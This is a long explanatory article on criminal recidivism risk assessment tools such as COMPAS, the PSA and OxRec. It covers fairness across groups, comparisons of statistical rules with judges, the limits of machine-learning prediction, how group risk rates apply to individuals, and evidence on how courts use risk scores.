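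*Risk assessment and recidivism among Indigenous and non-Indigenous persons*, published in December 2025, pools 45 studies with 86,409 people from North America and Australasia. It covers the psychopathy checklist, the Level of Service instruments (the family that includes the LSI-R) and an instrument for adolescents. The median correlation between scores and reoffending was 0.28 for Indigenous people and 0.29 for others, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Results varied a good deal between studies, and there was some evidence that the Level of Service total score predicted reoffending less well for Indigenous people.

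This is fairly reassuring about ranking, but it doesn't resolve Ewert's complaint. The analysis covers only one of the five instruments he challenged, the psychopathy checklist. Similar correlations don't show that the instruments are well calibrated for Indigenous prisoners.

### Judges make unequal errors too

Defenders of risk assessment instruments reply that the alternative, a judge's own opinion, may be worse. Flores and colleagues argued that the justice system may already be biased against poor minorities, and that instruments could reduce that bias even if they don't remove it. They worried that policymakers would read ProPublica's story and go back to unaided judgement.

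The mathematics supports part of this reply. Kleinberg and colleagues noted that their result also applies to people. If two groups have different base rates, a judge whose predictions are right equally often for both will also make unequal errors, unless those predictions are perfect. So a racial gap in an instrument's false positive rates is not, by itself, a reason to prefer the judge.

It doesn't follow that instruments are fairer than judges. To compare them, researchers would need to know how often judges detain Black and white defendants who would not have offended. That is very hard to count because of selective labels: nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. COMPAS's errors were easier to find because Broward County released many people with high scores and kept a record of those scores, which ProPublica obtained through a public records request.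 Judges rarely write down a probability for each defendant. When judges use an instrument, the errors defendants experience also depend on when the judge overrides the score, and for whom.

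## Can more data, better algorithms or human judgement predict much better?

Current instruments score a reoffender above a non-reoffender roughly 60 to 75 times in 100, which is an AUC of 0.60 to 0.75. They would have to do far better for most high-risk labels to be right when the violence being predicted is rare. Suppose that 3% of defendants would have a new violent arrest, and that their scores and those of the other defendants follow bell curves of equal width. For half of the high-risk labels to be right, and for them to catch half of the defendants who would have such an arrest, the AUC would have to be about 0.94. With an AUC of 0.80, labels that were right half the time would catch only about one in 45 of those defendants.

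### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared an expert's informal judgement with a fixed statistical rule. In all but one, the rule was at least as accurate. By the 1990s there were 136 such studies, on many subjects besides crime. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl concluded that the rule was "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the expert.

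In the full meta-analysis, which Grove and others published in 2000, rules were only about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Rules were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, experts were clearly better in 6 to 16%, and the rest were close. (Meehl later made a stronger claim, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that experts came out ahead in no more than 5%.) This is good reason to prefer a rule to an unaided expert, but a 10% gain in accuracy would still leave most predictions of rare violence wrong.

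Rules do well partly because they treat the same facts the same way every time. People are less consistent, and they often use less of the file than they think. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail decisions in which a rule using only two factors best matched the decisions of three-quarters of the participants.

### Volunteers against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, seemed to contradict this finding. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record. The participants guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years.

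The volunteers were right 62% of the time on average. Dartmouth College's release, *Court software may be no more accurate than web survey takers* (2018), reported that pooling the answers of the 20 volunteers who assessed each defendant raised accuracy to 67%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS. GCN (2018), a news site for government officials, reported that Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University had also matched COMPAS, using a few rules about age, sex and previous convictions.

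Dressel and Farid contrasted their two facts with the 137 that COMPAS collects. That makes COMPAS look more wasteful than it is, since its violence scale combines only five measures, according to its maker. A bail hearing has one judge rather than a panel of 20, so the 62% accuracy of people judging alone is the fairer figure to compare with COMPAS. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, four of whom worked for the federal courts' administrative office, disputed Dressel and Farid's conclusions in a published reply.

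The volunteers and COMPAS agreed on only 69.2% of the defendants, so two methods can be about equally accurate and still disagree about many individuals. The published percentages also imply that both were wrong about roughly 185 of the 1,000 defendants, compared with about 115 if their mistakes had been unrelated. Both methods evidently made wrong predictions about some people who did not do what others with similar records usually do.

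Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the earlier experiment had made the task too easy by telling volunteers immediately after each guess whether they were right, which judges may never find out. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with new volunteers, chose at random who would get this feedback, and added a second task, predicting arrests for violence. The last column of the table is one minus the base rate.

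| Outcome | Base rate | Volunteers without feedback | Volunteers with feedback | COMPAS | Calling everyone safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 52% |
| New violent arrest | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

The researchers replicated the original result for predictions of any new arrest. For violence, volunteers without feedback were inaccurate because they predicted it far too often, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate. Feedback led them to predict it less often. COMPAS was 89% accurate for violence, but predicting that nobody would be violent would have been just as accurate.

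Ranking is a better test when the outcome is rare. Lin and colleagues used records of 1,954 people on probation, 9% of whom went back to prison or jail. When volunteers saw only age, sex and the number of past arrests, they ranked people about as well as the statistical models did. Other volunteers saw descriptions of ten risk factors from the LSI-R, such as work, drinking and friends. The half of the group they considered riskiest contained 58% of the people who were locked up again, compared with 50% expected for a randomly chosen half. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by the LSI-R and 80% when ranked by the researchers' own regression.

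The volunteers did about as well with the extra facts as without them. The extra information had not confused them, but unlike the regression, they failed to use it. Even so, only about 14% of the people in the regression's riskier half were locked up again, compared with 10% in the volunteers' riskier half.

The participants were volunteers, not judges, and every fact they saw was relevant. Real case files also contain victims' statements, lawyers' arguments and much that is irrelevant to risk. Lin and colleagues suspected that this extra material would make unaided judgement worse, but did not test it. They suggested that courts could ask judges to write down their estimates and later tell them what happened. This might correct a habit of overestimating risk, though they thought it would be harder to improve how judges rank people.

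### The New York bail study

The best evidence that an algorithm could outperform real judges comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). The study used New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013 and gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The algorithm used only information that the judges had at the hearing. The main outcome was whether the defendant missed court.

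Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers used this to get around part of the selective labels problem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge and a strict judge are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants, so the two groups are alike on average. The lenient judge releases 900 people, and 130 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 800, and 110 of them miss court. The algorithm then picks the 100 people with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 900 to jail as well. Because the lenient judge released them, their outcomes are on record and don't have to be guessed. If 50 of those 100 missed court, then 80 of the remaining 800 did. The algorithm would therefore jail as many people as the strict judge, but 80 of those released would miss court instead of 110.

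The judges were poor at recognising the riskiest defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that they released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. When stricter judges jailed more people, they took them from all levels of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants who faced minor charges.

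In simulations, following the algorithm could cut what the study called crime (mostly missed hearings) by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. A city could also choose a policy in between and get part of each reduction, but it could not get both in full.

Both figures depend on assumptions that Kleinberg and colleagues could not check by comparing lenient and strict judges. The algorithm would release some people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would behave from the behaviour of released people with similar records. If judges had jailed them because of something missing from the data, such as a threat, the estimate would be too optimistic. The researchers tried several assumptions about how much such missing facts mattered. The simulation also assumes that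 judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations and that they were trying to prevent the outcome it predicts.

Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's where they made such mistakes improved results, but replacing all their decisions improved results only for some ways of weighing jail against misconduct.

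The study is stronger evidence against the judges than for machine learning. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges at reducing crime. Its training data didn't include who had missed court, so its advantage presumably came from applying the judges' usual standards consistently, which a much simpler rule can also do. But some rules do worse than judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite Eli Ben-Michael and others (2025), who found that the PSA's recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges did when working without it.

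### Do more complex models predict violence better?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, and only one advanced system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They suggest that the kind of data involved may explain the mixed evidence. Machine learning improves predictions most for images, sound and text, which have complex patterns, while a criminal record is usually a short list of facts whose effects can more or less be added together.

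For violence specifically, there is a review from July 2026 by Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, in *Machine learning for violence prediction*. It covers 38 studies of 40 models, mostly random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. The published AUCs run from 0.50 to 0.99, and several are above the 0.94 that a label for rare violence would need. But only three studies (8%) tested a model on people from another place or period:

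| What the American model predicted | Cases of the outcome in the original data | AUC on the original data | AUC on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent reoffending within six months | 1,755 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Violent reoffending within two years | 8,526 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Violent crime, tested on a later period | 5,771 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Violent behaviour, partly from text | 54 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

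The two models of violent reoffending come from Wang and others (2023), the study that the reviewers rated as the most carefully done. When tested in another place, both models were about as accurate as the older instruments.

The text-based model is the best evidence in the review that much higher accuracy is possible, because its AUC was still 0.91 at a new site. But that result came from only 54 cases, and the model's designers did not report calibration. Another model, with 67 variables and only 26 violent patients, also had an AUC of 0.91. When there are more variables than violent patients, a flexible model can fit the chance characteristics of those patients almost perfectly.

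Kozhevnikova and colleagues rated 82% of the studies as having a high risk of bias and concluded that they could not recommend any of the models for use. The 82% is partly tied to the 8%, because under their rules one weak area is normally enough for a high-risk rating if nobody has tested the model on outside data. Two of the reviewers, Yukhnenko and Fazel, also helped create OxMore, which uses the kind of simpler statistics that the review recommends for routine data. However, the published counts support the review's criticisms of the small samples.

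Models that process text might find information that a checklist leaves out. In one American study, BERT, an early language model from Google, predicted violence by patients from clinical notes with an AUC of 0.78. A Dutch neural network that also used text reached 0.79. Neither was tested on outside data. The review's search ran to September 2025, but none of its 38 studies used a large language model of the kind behind today's chatbots, so the review can't show whether one could predict violence better from the same notes.

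### Why accuracy may have a ceiling

Farid thought that COMPAS had reached a ceiling, according to GCN. A much larger test, on outcomes other than crime, also suggests that clever modelling alone doesn't help much. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and others described in 2020, 160 teams had almost 13,000 variables on about 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to the age of nine. They tried to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15, including school grades and eviction. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, but only about 5% in the other four outcomes. These models were barely better than a regression with four predictors.

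It is unlikely that all 160 teams overlooked a much better algorithm for those data. But the result doesn't show that teenagers' lives are unpredictable, because the teams had only about 2,000 families to learn from, and even 13,000 survey answers leave out much of what happens in a home.

A shortage of cases is the easiest limit to remove. Kozhevnikova and colleagues used a guideline of at least 20 cases of the outcome for each variable in a complex model, and half of the 40 models had fewer than ten per variable. By that guideline, a model with 41 variables would need 820 violent people, or about 27,000 defendants at a base rate of 3%. A national register can supply that many, unlike a single hospital. More cases would make the published figures more trustworthy, though not necessarily higher. Wang's two-year model had over 200 cases per variable, but its AUC fell to 0.68 when it was tested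 elsewhere.

Better records could supply some of the missing measurements. In Lin and colleagues' study, the regression ranked people better once it had the ten extra factors. An officer could also record whether someone has threatened a witness or has started drinking again. But once the obvious facts are included, the gains from adding more may shrink quickly. The Ministry of Justice researchers had more than 1,500 variables to choose from, and most of the men their model flagged still had no later conviction for serious violence.

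No algorithm can remove the uncertainty that comes from events after the assessment. If a man's next assault depends on who insults him in a bar 18 months after his hearing, a larger sample or a fuller file wouldn't capture the cause, because it hasn't happened yet. When two men with identical records turn out differently, researchers usually can't tell whether the records missed something or the cause arose after the assessment, so they can't say exactly how accurate predictions could become.

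Assessing people more often can let a model take account of some later events, such as a relapse or the loss of a home. OxMore updates its assessments every month, but its ranking improved only slightly. Monthly updates may be too slow, since Kozhevnikova and colleagues cite evidence that some events raise the risk of violence most in the first week. To respond in that time, a probation service would have to learn of the event and act within days.

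## What does a group's reoffending rate say about one person?

Suppose that 40 of 100 prisoners with a certain score reoffended within five years of release, and a parole board wants to know how likely another prisoner with the same score is to reoffend. The 40% rate describes what those 100 prisoners did. It is also the obvious estimate for him, but he wasn't one of them, and he will either reoffend or not.

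### The claim that the margin of error is too wide

Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in a 2007 article that risk instruments' estimates are too imprecise to mean much for one person. Defending the article later that year in *Authors' reply*, they asked how precisely an instrument can estimate risk in an individual case, given that people use it for life-and-death decisions.

Hart, Michie and Cooke start from the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. If 40 of 100 people reoffend, the interval runs from 31% to 50%. At the same rate, it would be 39% to 41% for 10,000 people and 17% to 69% for ten. Hart, Michie and Cooke applied the same formula to one person, as a group of one. For the prisoner in the example, that gives an interval from 4% to 92%.

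They did this for the VRAG and Static-99, using the groups on which the designers had built them. These are some of the results:

| Instrument and score group | People | Share who reoffended | Interval for the group | Claimed interval for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRAG, lowest of nine | 11 | 0% | 0–26% | 0–79% |
| VRAG, fifth of nine | 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| VRAG, highest of nine | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 21–100% |
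| Static-99, score of 0 | 107 | 13% | 8–21% | 0–84% |
| Static-99, score of 6 or more | 129 | 52% | 43–60% | 6–95% |

The intervals in the last column overlap almost completely, even those for the lowest and highest groups. Hart, Michie and Cooke concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for an individual. They thought the instruments might still be acceptable for low-stakes decisions, such as how often to see someone.

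### Why a group of one has no interval

Imrey and Dawid (2015) rejected the calculation in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. The formula works on counts of people, so a reoffending rate of 40% in a group of one would mean that four-tenths of a person reoffended. A real sample of one contains either one reoffender or none. Even for such a sample the formula is unreliable, because if the true risk is 20%, its "95%" interval includes that figure only 80% of the time.

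Whatever the sample size, the confidence interval describes the reoffending rate among everyone with the same score. A sample of ten people gives a poor estimate of that rate, and a sample of one gives a worse estimate. Neither estimates a particular prisoner's own risk, because the data don't include what he did after release.

A card game that Hart, Michie and Cooke used as an illustration shows the mistake. A player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. Their method gives an interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal, but the chance is known exactly, because 39 of the 52 cards win. The player doesn't know which card will come next, and the 75% already accounts for that.

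They may have been asking instead how much risk varies among people with the same score. Imrey and Dawid showed that ordinary follow-up data can't answer this either. Their example, adapted here to a rate of 40%, compares two imaginary populations. In one, everybody has a 40% risk, while in the other, 40% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If two people are picked at random from either population, there is a 16% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that just one does, and a 36% chance that neither does. Larger random samples look the same in both populations too.

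Researchers would have to observe the same people repeatedly to tell the populations apart. A doctor can count how many migraines a patient has each month, and one research team interviewed 132 mentally ill people every week about violence and other events in their lives. But a parole board can't release the same person repeatedly to measure how often he attacks someone.

Later versions of the argument used regression instead. In 2010 Cooke and Michie used a formula that is meant for continuous measurements, such as height, and doesn't work for yes-or-no outcomes. Hart and Cooke used a valid formula in 2013, but their data covered only 90 men, 16 of whom reoffended or came under investigation again. Their intervals described the average risk of men with a given score. The intervals were wide because the sample was small, and would narrow with more data.

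### What survives of the objection

Some score groups are too small to give a reliable reoffending rate. All nine people in the VRAG's highest group were violent again, but a court shouldn't conclude that the next person placed in that group is certain to be. Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that the nine VRAG groups supported only three distinct levels of risk. Imrey and Dawid raised this to five by assuming that risk rises smoothly with the score, which allows data from each group to inform the estimates for the others. The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't always fit the data. On Static-99, it produces an interval of 5% to 10% for men with a score of 0, although 13% of them reoffended.

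People with the same score also differ in ways the instrument doesn't record, so the 40% is an average of risks that nobody knows. Imrey and Dawid call such a figure "individualized" rather than "individual" because it is a group's rate, matched to a few facts about the person. They think phrases such as "her risk" cause much of the confusion by making the figure sound like something the assessor found in her. An expert could instead tell the parole board that 40 of 100 prisoners with this man's score reoffended. The board would still need evidence that the instrument is well calibrated for the prisoners it sees.

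This is no reason to return to unaided judgement, because a psychiatrist can't calculate an interval for one unique person either. A court that insisted on one would have to give up every kind of risk assessment. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who helped create the VRAG, replied to Hart, Michie and Cooke that abandoning the instruments would make decisions less accurate, harming victims and restricting some offenders needlessly. Imrey and Dawid agreed that a method can reduce violence across many cases even if nobody learns which decisions prevented it.

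### One person belongs to many groups

In the Swedish conviction records, a boy who gets his first violent conviction at 17 belongs to three groups with different rates of reaching a third. The rate is 1% for his whole cohort, 26% for people with a violent conviction, and 36% for people first convicted between the ages of 15 and 18. All three figures are correct, and statisticians call the problem of choosing among them the reference class problem.

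The narrower a group is, the fewer people it contains, so the narrowest group can be too small to use, even though it seems the natural choice. The Catalan instrument RisCanvi records 43 facts about each prisoner. Even if each fact were only a yes or no, there would be almost nine trillion possible combinations. A group that matched a prisoner on all 43 would probably contain only him, so there would be no known outcome from which to calculate a reoffending rate.

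According to Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014), there is little evidence that a group's reoffending rate settles on a true value as the group gets narrower. Even a coin toss might be predictable to someone who knew enough about the flip, the coin and the table, and the chance of heads would then be 0 or 1 rather than a half.

Dawid concluded that a risk always depends on the information it is based on. Suppose that prisoners with a certain score reoffend at a rate of 40%, and that half of these prisoners have a job waiting for them. Of those with a job waiting, 25% reoffend, compared with 55% of the others. The right figure for one of these prisoners is 40% if the parole board knows only the score, and either 25% or 55% if it also knows whether the prisoner has a job waiting.

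For a prisoner seeking parole, Dawid would consider everything he knew and decide what odds he would accept on a bet that the man will be violent. Other people could then judge Dawid's past forecasts, which should be well calibrated both overall and within any subgroup they could identify from the information he had, such as men with jobs.

The more detail a forecaster uses, the harder this test is to pass. Dawid therefore suggested that courts might do better to rely on a few facts, which a statute could list. A person could still appeal by arguing that the list left out something important, such as a good reason for a missed hearing.

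### When equally accurate models disagree

People who agree on the facts about a person can still disagree on how much weight to give each one. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* examines how much this matters, using 78 models built from data on earlier releases from Catalan prisons. All used RisCanvi's 43 facts and were about equally accurate, but they weighted the facts quite differently. Each model then scored the same 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison for a new crime within five years.

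Two models chosen at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. For the other 570 or so people, the label depended on which model the researchers used, and two randomly chosen models would disagree roughly 30% of the time. Most of these people were close to the cut-off.

By the study's formula, 78 models that are each right 65% of the time might agree with one another only 54% of the time. These models agreed much more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people, so a prisoner whom all 78 label a reoffender may still never reoffend. They were also built under similar rules. For example, none could lower someone's score because of a bad sign such as drug abuse. Other researchers have often found more disagreement, including in the COMPAS data.

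The study proposes giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces for him. Compared with the researchers' basic single model, this would have wrongly labelled about 200 fewer people in the 2019 group as reoffenders, but it would have missed about 75 more people who returned to prison. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders labelled correctly, hardly changed (70.6% against 70.0%). The policy therefore mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, much as a higher cut-off would.

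The better argument for using the lowest score is fairness. A prisoner usually can't see the scoring rule, so he can't show that an equally good rule would have scored him lower. Using the lowest score gives him the benefit of the doubt without an appeal. The researchers recommend this only for punitive decisions. If a high score gave someone a place on a treatment programme, using the lowest score could deny help to people who need it.

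### Evidence about a class and evidence about a case

Courts face the same problem with most scientific testimony. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, divide it into two kinds. "Framework" evidence reports what research has found about a class of people or events. "Diagnostic" evidence is an opinion that the case before the court is an example of it. (Monahan also wrote the 1981 review of psychiatrists' predictions.)

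Faigman and colleagues give the example of a 38-year-old woman with breast cancer who sues her doctor for not recommending a mammogram. One expert testifies that, according to research, the best age for screening is between 40 and 50. Another says that, based on his experience with hundreds of patients, the doctor should have told this woman to have a mammogram at 35. The first expert gives framework evidence and the second gives diagnostic evidence. Faigman and colleagues argue that courts should use different standards for admitting each kind, and that judges rarely explain why they let an expert move from one to the other.

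On this view, "40 of 100 people with this score reoffended" is framework evidence. The opposing lawyer can check the defendant's score by adding up the points again. "This man will reoffend" is diagnostic evidence, and an expert who says it should have to show some ability to tell the 40 who reoffend from the 60 who don't. James Grigson, the psychiatrist in the *Barefoot* case, claimed to have that ability.

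The distinction is harder to apply to predictions than to diagnoses, because whether a man will reoffend may depend on things that haven't happened yet. When a court asks whether benzene caused a man's leukaemia, there is already an answer, even if nobody can find it.

Evidence about a group is enough when the decision applies to the whole group. The *G2i Knowledge Brief* (MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, 2017) discusses *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), in which the US Supreme Court barred the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. Research on how adolescents develop could support that rule without showing that any particular 17-year-old was immature. A parole board decides about each prisoner separately, so it has to use evidence about the group to draw a conclusion about the person.

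### Insurance, medicine and confinement

Insurers apply group rates to individuals. They charge young drivers more because as a group they have more accidents, without knowing which of them will crash. Imrey and Dawid pointed out that if the argument about intervals were sound, it would also count against insurance pricing, medical prognosis and lending.

People also make irreversible decisions based on group rates. Dawid quotes the actress Angelina Jolie, who had both breasts removed after doctors estimated that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The estimate reflected a faulty gene she shared with other women, and she acknowledged that the risk varies from woman to woman. Few people would say she should have ignored the estimate because it came from a group.

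The statistical reasoning is the same for a prisoner, so any argument for treating confinement differently needs another basis. Jolie made the choice herself to protect her own health, whereas a parole board imposes its decision on the prisoner to protect others. An insurer that misjudges individual drivers can still do its job if premiums cover claims overall, and a careful driver who is overcharged loses some money but still gets insurance. If the board keeps all 100 people with the same score in prison, the 60 who would not have reoffended lose years of freedom. Many people also object to confining anyone for something they haven't done.

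Insurers can also correct their mistakes. A young driver who goes a year without an accident can earn a discount, because the insurer now has evidence about him as well as his group. A prisoner can behave well in custody, but he can't show that he would have gone a year without offending if he had been free.

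## What happens when courts, prisons and probation services use the scores?

An instrument can rank people well and still change nothing, because a judge may ignore the score or may have made the same decision without it. Validation studies can't detect this, so researchers have to compare decisions made with and without the score to find out what effect it has.

Few researchers had studied the effects of using risk assessment instruments when the instruments spread. In 2018, Stevenson wrote in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that there was "virtually no evidence" on how they affected incarceration, crime or racial disparities. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) cites a survey from 2019 in which close to two-thirds of American jurisdictions used an instrument for pretrial release decisions.

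### Kentucky's judges and the default they could override

In 2011 Kentucky made judges consider a risk score when setting bail. Release without money bail became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though a judge could override it by giving a reason. The economist Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from the state. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without money bail. Only 29% were released that way after the first bail decision.

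The law changed how judges set bail, but the share of defendants released from jail rose only slightly. Many of those who used to get money bail had presumably paid it and gone home, so dropping the payment didn't free them. Missed hearings and new arrests also rose. Judges then gradually returned to their old habits. By 2016 more than half of the early gain had disappeared, according to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, which also reports that changes in the law had given judges more freedom to ignore the recommendations.

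Kentucky judges paid some attention to the risk assessments. Albright (2023) studied bail decisions there from 2011 to 2013, when the predictions that judges received stayed the same but the recommendations attached to them changed. The judges' decisions changed too, so the recommendations had an effect separate from any information in the scores. One possible reason is that a recommendation partly shields a judge from blame if a released defendant commits a serious crime.

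Kentucky got a much larger change by letting some people arrested for minor offences go home without an individual decision by a judge, under its Administrative Release programme. Albright (2025) found that the programme raised the share of eligible defendants released without paying bail by 50 percentage points, more than tripling the earlier rate. Some of them would otherwise have paid and got out, so the number of people in jail may not have fallen by as much.

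Kentucky's judges weren't unusual. A federal judge found that judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*, by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan.

### Virginia's judges and young offenders

In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide instrument for sentencing drug, theft and fraud offenders. The state wanted to give alternative sentences to about a quarter of the non-violent offenders bound for prison or jail, choosing those least likely to reoffend. Judges remained free to disagree, and Garrett, Monahan and a colleague later found that fewer than half of the people rated low-risk received an alternative sentence.

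Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argued from case studies of Kentucky and Virginia that the effects of such tools depend heavily on how judges use them. In their fuller study of Virginia, they found that judges gave people with high scores longer sentences than they would have before, and people with low scores shorter ones. But total incarceration did not fall, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending did either. Judges also seemed to rely on the score less over time.

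Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the instrument gives them extra points, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Judges in Virginia kept doing so. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would count this as a mistake in prediction, but a judge may know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence would be unjust. If judges won't use one of the best predictors against people, the score can't reduce crime as much as its accuracy implies.

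### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In a before-and-after study, some other change can look like the effect of the instrument. Kosuke Imai and others avoided this problem in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a court received the PSA report in only some cases, chosen effectively at random. In 2023 they published results for 1,891 cases.

The report had little overall effect on the court's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There was weak evidence that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. It made little difference to racial gaps.

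The court's choice between cash bail and release on a signed promise matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the court did not see the PSA report, and in about 75% when it did. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened without the report.

In a later paper from the same trial, Eli Ben-Michael and others found that the PSA's recommendations misclassified more defendants than the unaided court did. They also found that seeing the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. The court may have been right to ignore many of them.

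The trial is the best-designed study of the PSA's effects, but it covers one county and is too small to detect modest changes in rare outcomes. If 5% of defendants would normally be arrested for a new violent crime, a trial of this size could easily miss a fall to 4%.

### The same score for different people

Overrides can bring back a disparity that the score itself does not contain. In a 2019 paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants with a moderate score than for similar white defendants with the same score. (Criminal Legal News reports this finding but appears to credit it to Stevenson by mistake.)

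Albright found that the gap arose partly because judges in whiter parts of the state followed the new default more often, so white defendants were more likely to benefit from it. But a gap also remained among defendants who came before the same judge. Facts missing from the data, such as how badly a victim was hurt, might explain some of it.

Stevenson's study found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for trends that differed by region. This is compatible with Albright's result, because Albright looked at the kind of bail judges first set, while Stevenson looked at who stayed in jail. A study of the instrument alone would have missed the problem, since everyone in Albright's comparison had the right score.

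### Experts who know who is paying

The score can also depend on who asks for it. American courts often hear about risk from an expert hired by the prosecution or the defence. Daniel Murrie and others (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files of sexual offenders, using Static-99R and the Hare Psychopathy Checklist. The researchers led some of them to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

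The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. In the case with the largest gap, the two groups' averages were 0.85 standard deviations apart. If the scores followed bell curves, a prosecution expert would give that offender a higher score than a defence expert in about 73 of 100 randomly chosen pairs. The gaps were generally smaller on Static-99R, whose items are mostly facts such as the offender's age, than on the checklist, which requires judgements about traits such as lack of remorse.

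The experts were randomly assigned to a side, so the result can't be due to lawyers picking experts who already agreed with them. In real cases lawyers do pick their experts, which could widen the gap. Studies whose assessors weren't hired by either side may therefore overstate how accurate the scores are in court.

### OxRec: seven years with the wrong formulas

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges about suspects and offenders, including how likely each one is to reoffend. Since 2018, its staff have had to complete OxRec for every advisory report. The instrument uses 13 answers to calculate the percentage risk of any reoffending and of violent reoffending, and gives each risk a label. For any reoffending within two years, "medium" starts at 30% and "high" at 50%. For violent reoffending, the thresholds are 10% and 30%.

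The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined OxRec in 2025. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, published in February 2026, concludes that the software had never produced a correct risk estimate. Staff were using it more than 43,500 times a year.

The inspectors found three mistakes in the code:

- Programmers had swapped the formulas for people who had been in detention and people who had not. This made the risk too low for the first group and too high for the second.
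- The software treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. For these people the two mistakes cancelled out, because the swap then gave them the right formula.
- The weight for drug problems in the general score was 0.512 instead of 0.571. By itself this is a small slip, which would lower a drug user's estimated risk from 40% to about 38%.

The software also left out two items from the original model. The probation service dropped migration background to avoid discrimination, and the software gave everyone the same partial weight for it instead. Serious mental illness, such as psychosis, was missing from the Dutch data used to test the model, so the software scored everyone as if they had no such illness, and its estimates were too low for people who did.

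To measure the combined effect, the inspectors ran all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through both the correct formulas and the probation service's version.

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Label too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Label too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average error when the risk was too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error when the risk was too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

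The errors for violence were smaller because the two formulas that programmers had swapped are more alike for violence.

These are shares of possible combinations of answers, not of people. The simulation counts each combination once, however common it is, so it can't show how many of the 43,500 assessments a year had the wrong label. The press release from the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), put the errors at "approximately a quarter of the recommendations", but the simulation's figure was 21% of possible combinations.

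The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. The swap lowered the estimated risk for people held for six months or more, who account for three of the four possible answers about time in detention. It raised the estimated risk for suspects and offenders who are not in detention, whom staff also assess in practice. The real errors may therefore have included more overestimates than the table suggests.

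### Why nobody noticed

A programmer could have found the swap by working out a few cases by hand from the published formulas and comparing the answers with the software's output. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the probation service lacked adequate software tests. No single person or committee was responsible for the algorithms, and knowledge about them was scattered across three organisations. The service also did not regularly check predictions against what people went on to do.

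Probation officers had little chance of noticing either. They could not see the weights, and an estimate of 34% looks plausible even when it should be 39%. They also often never learn whether someone reoffended.

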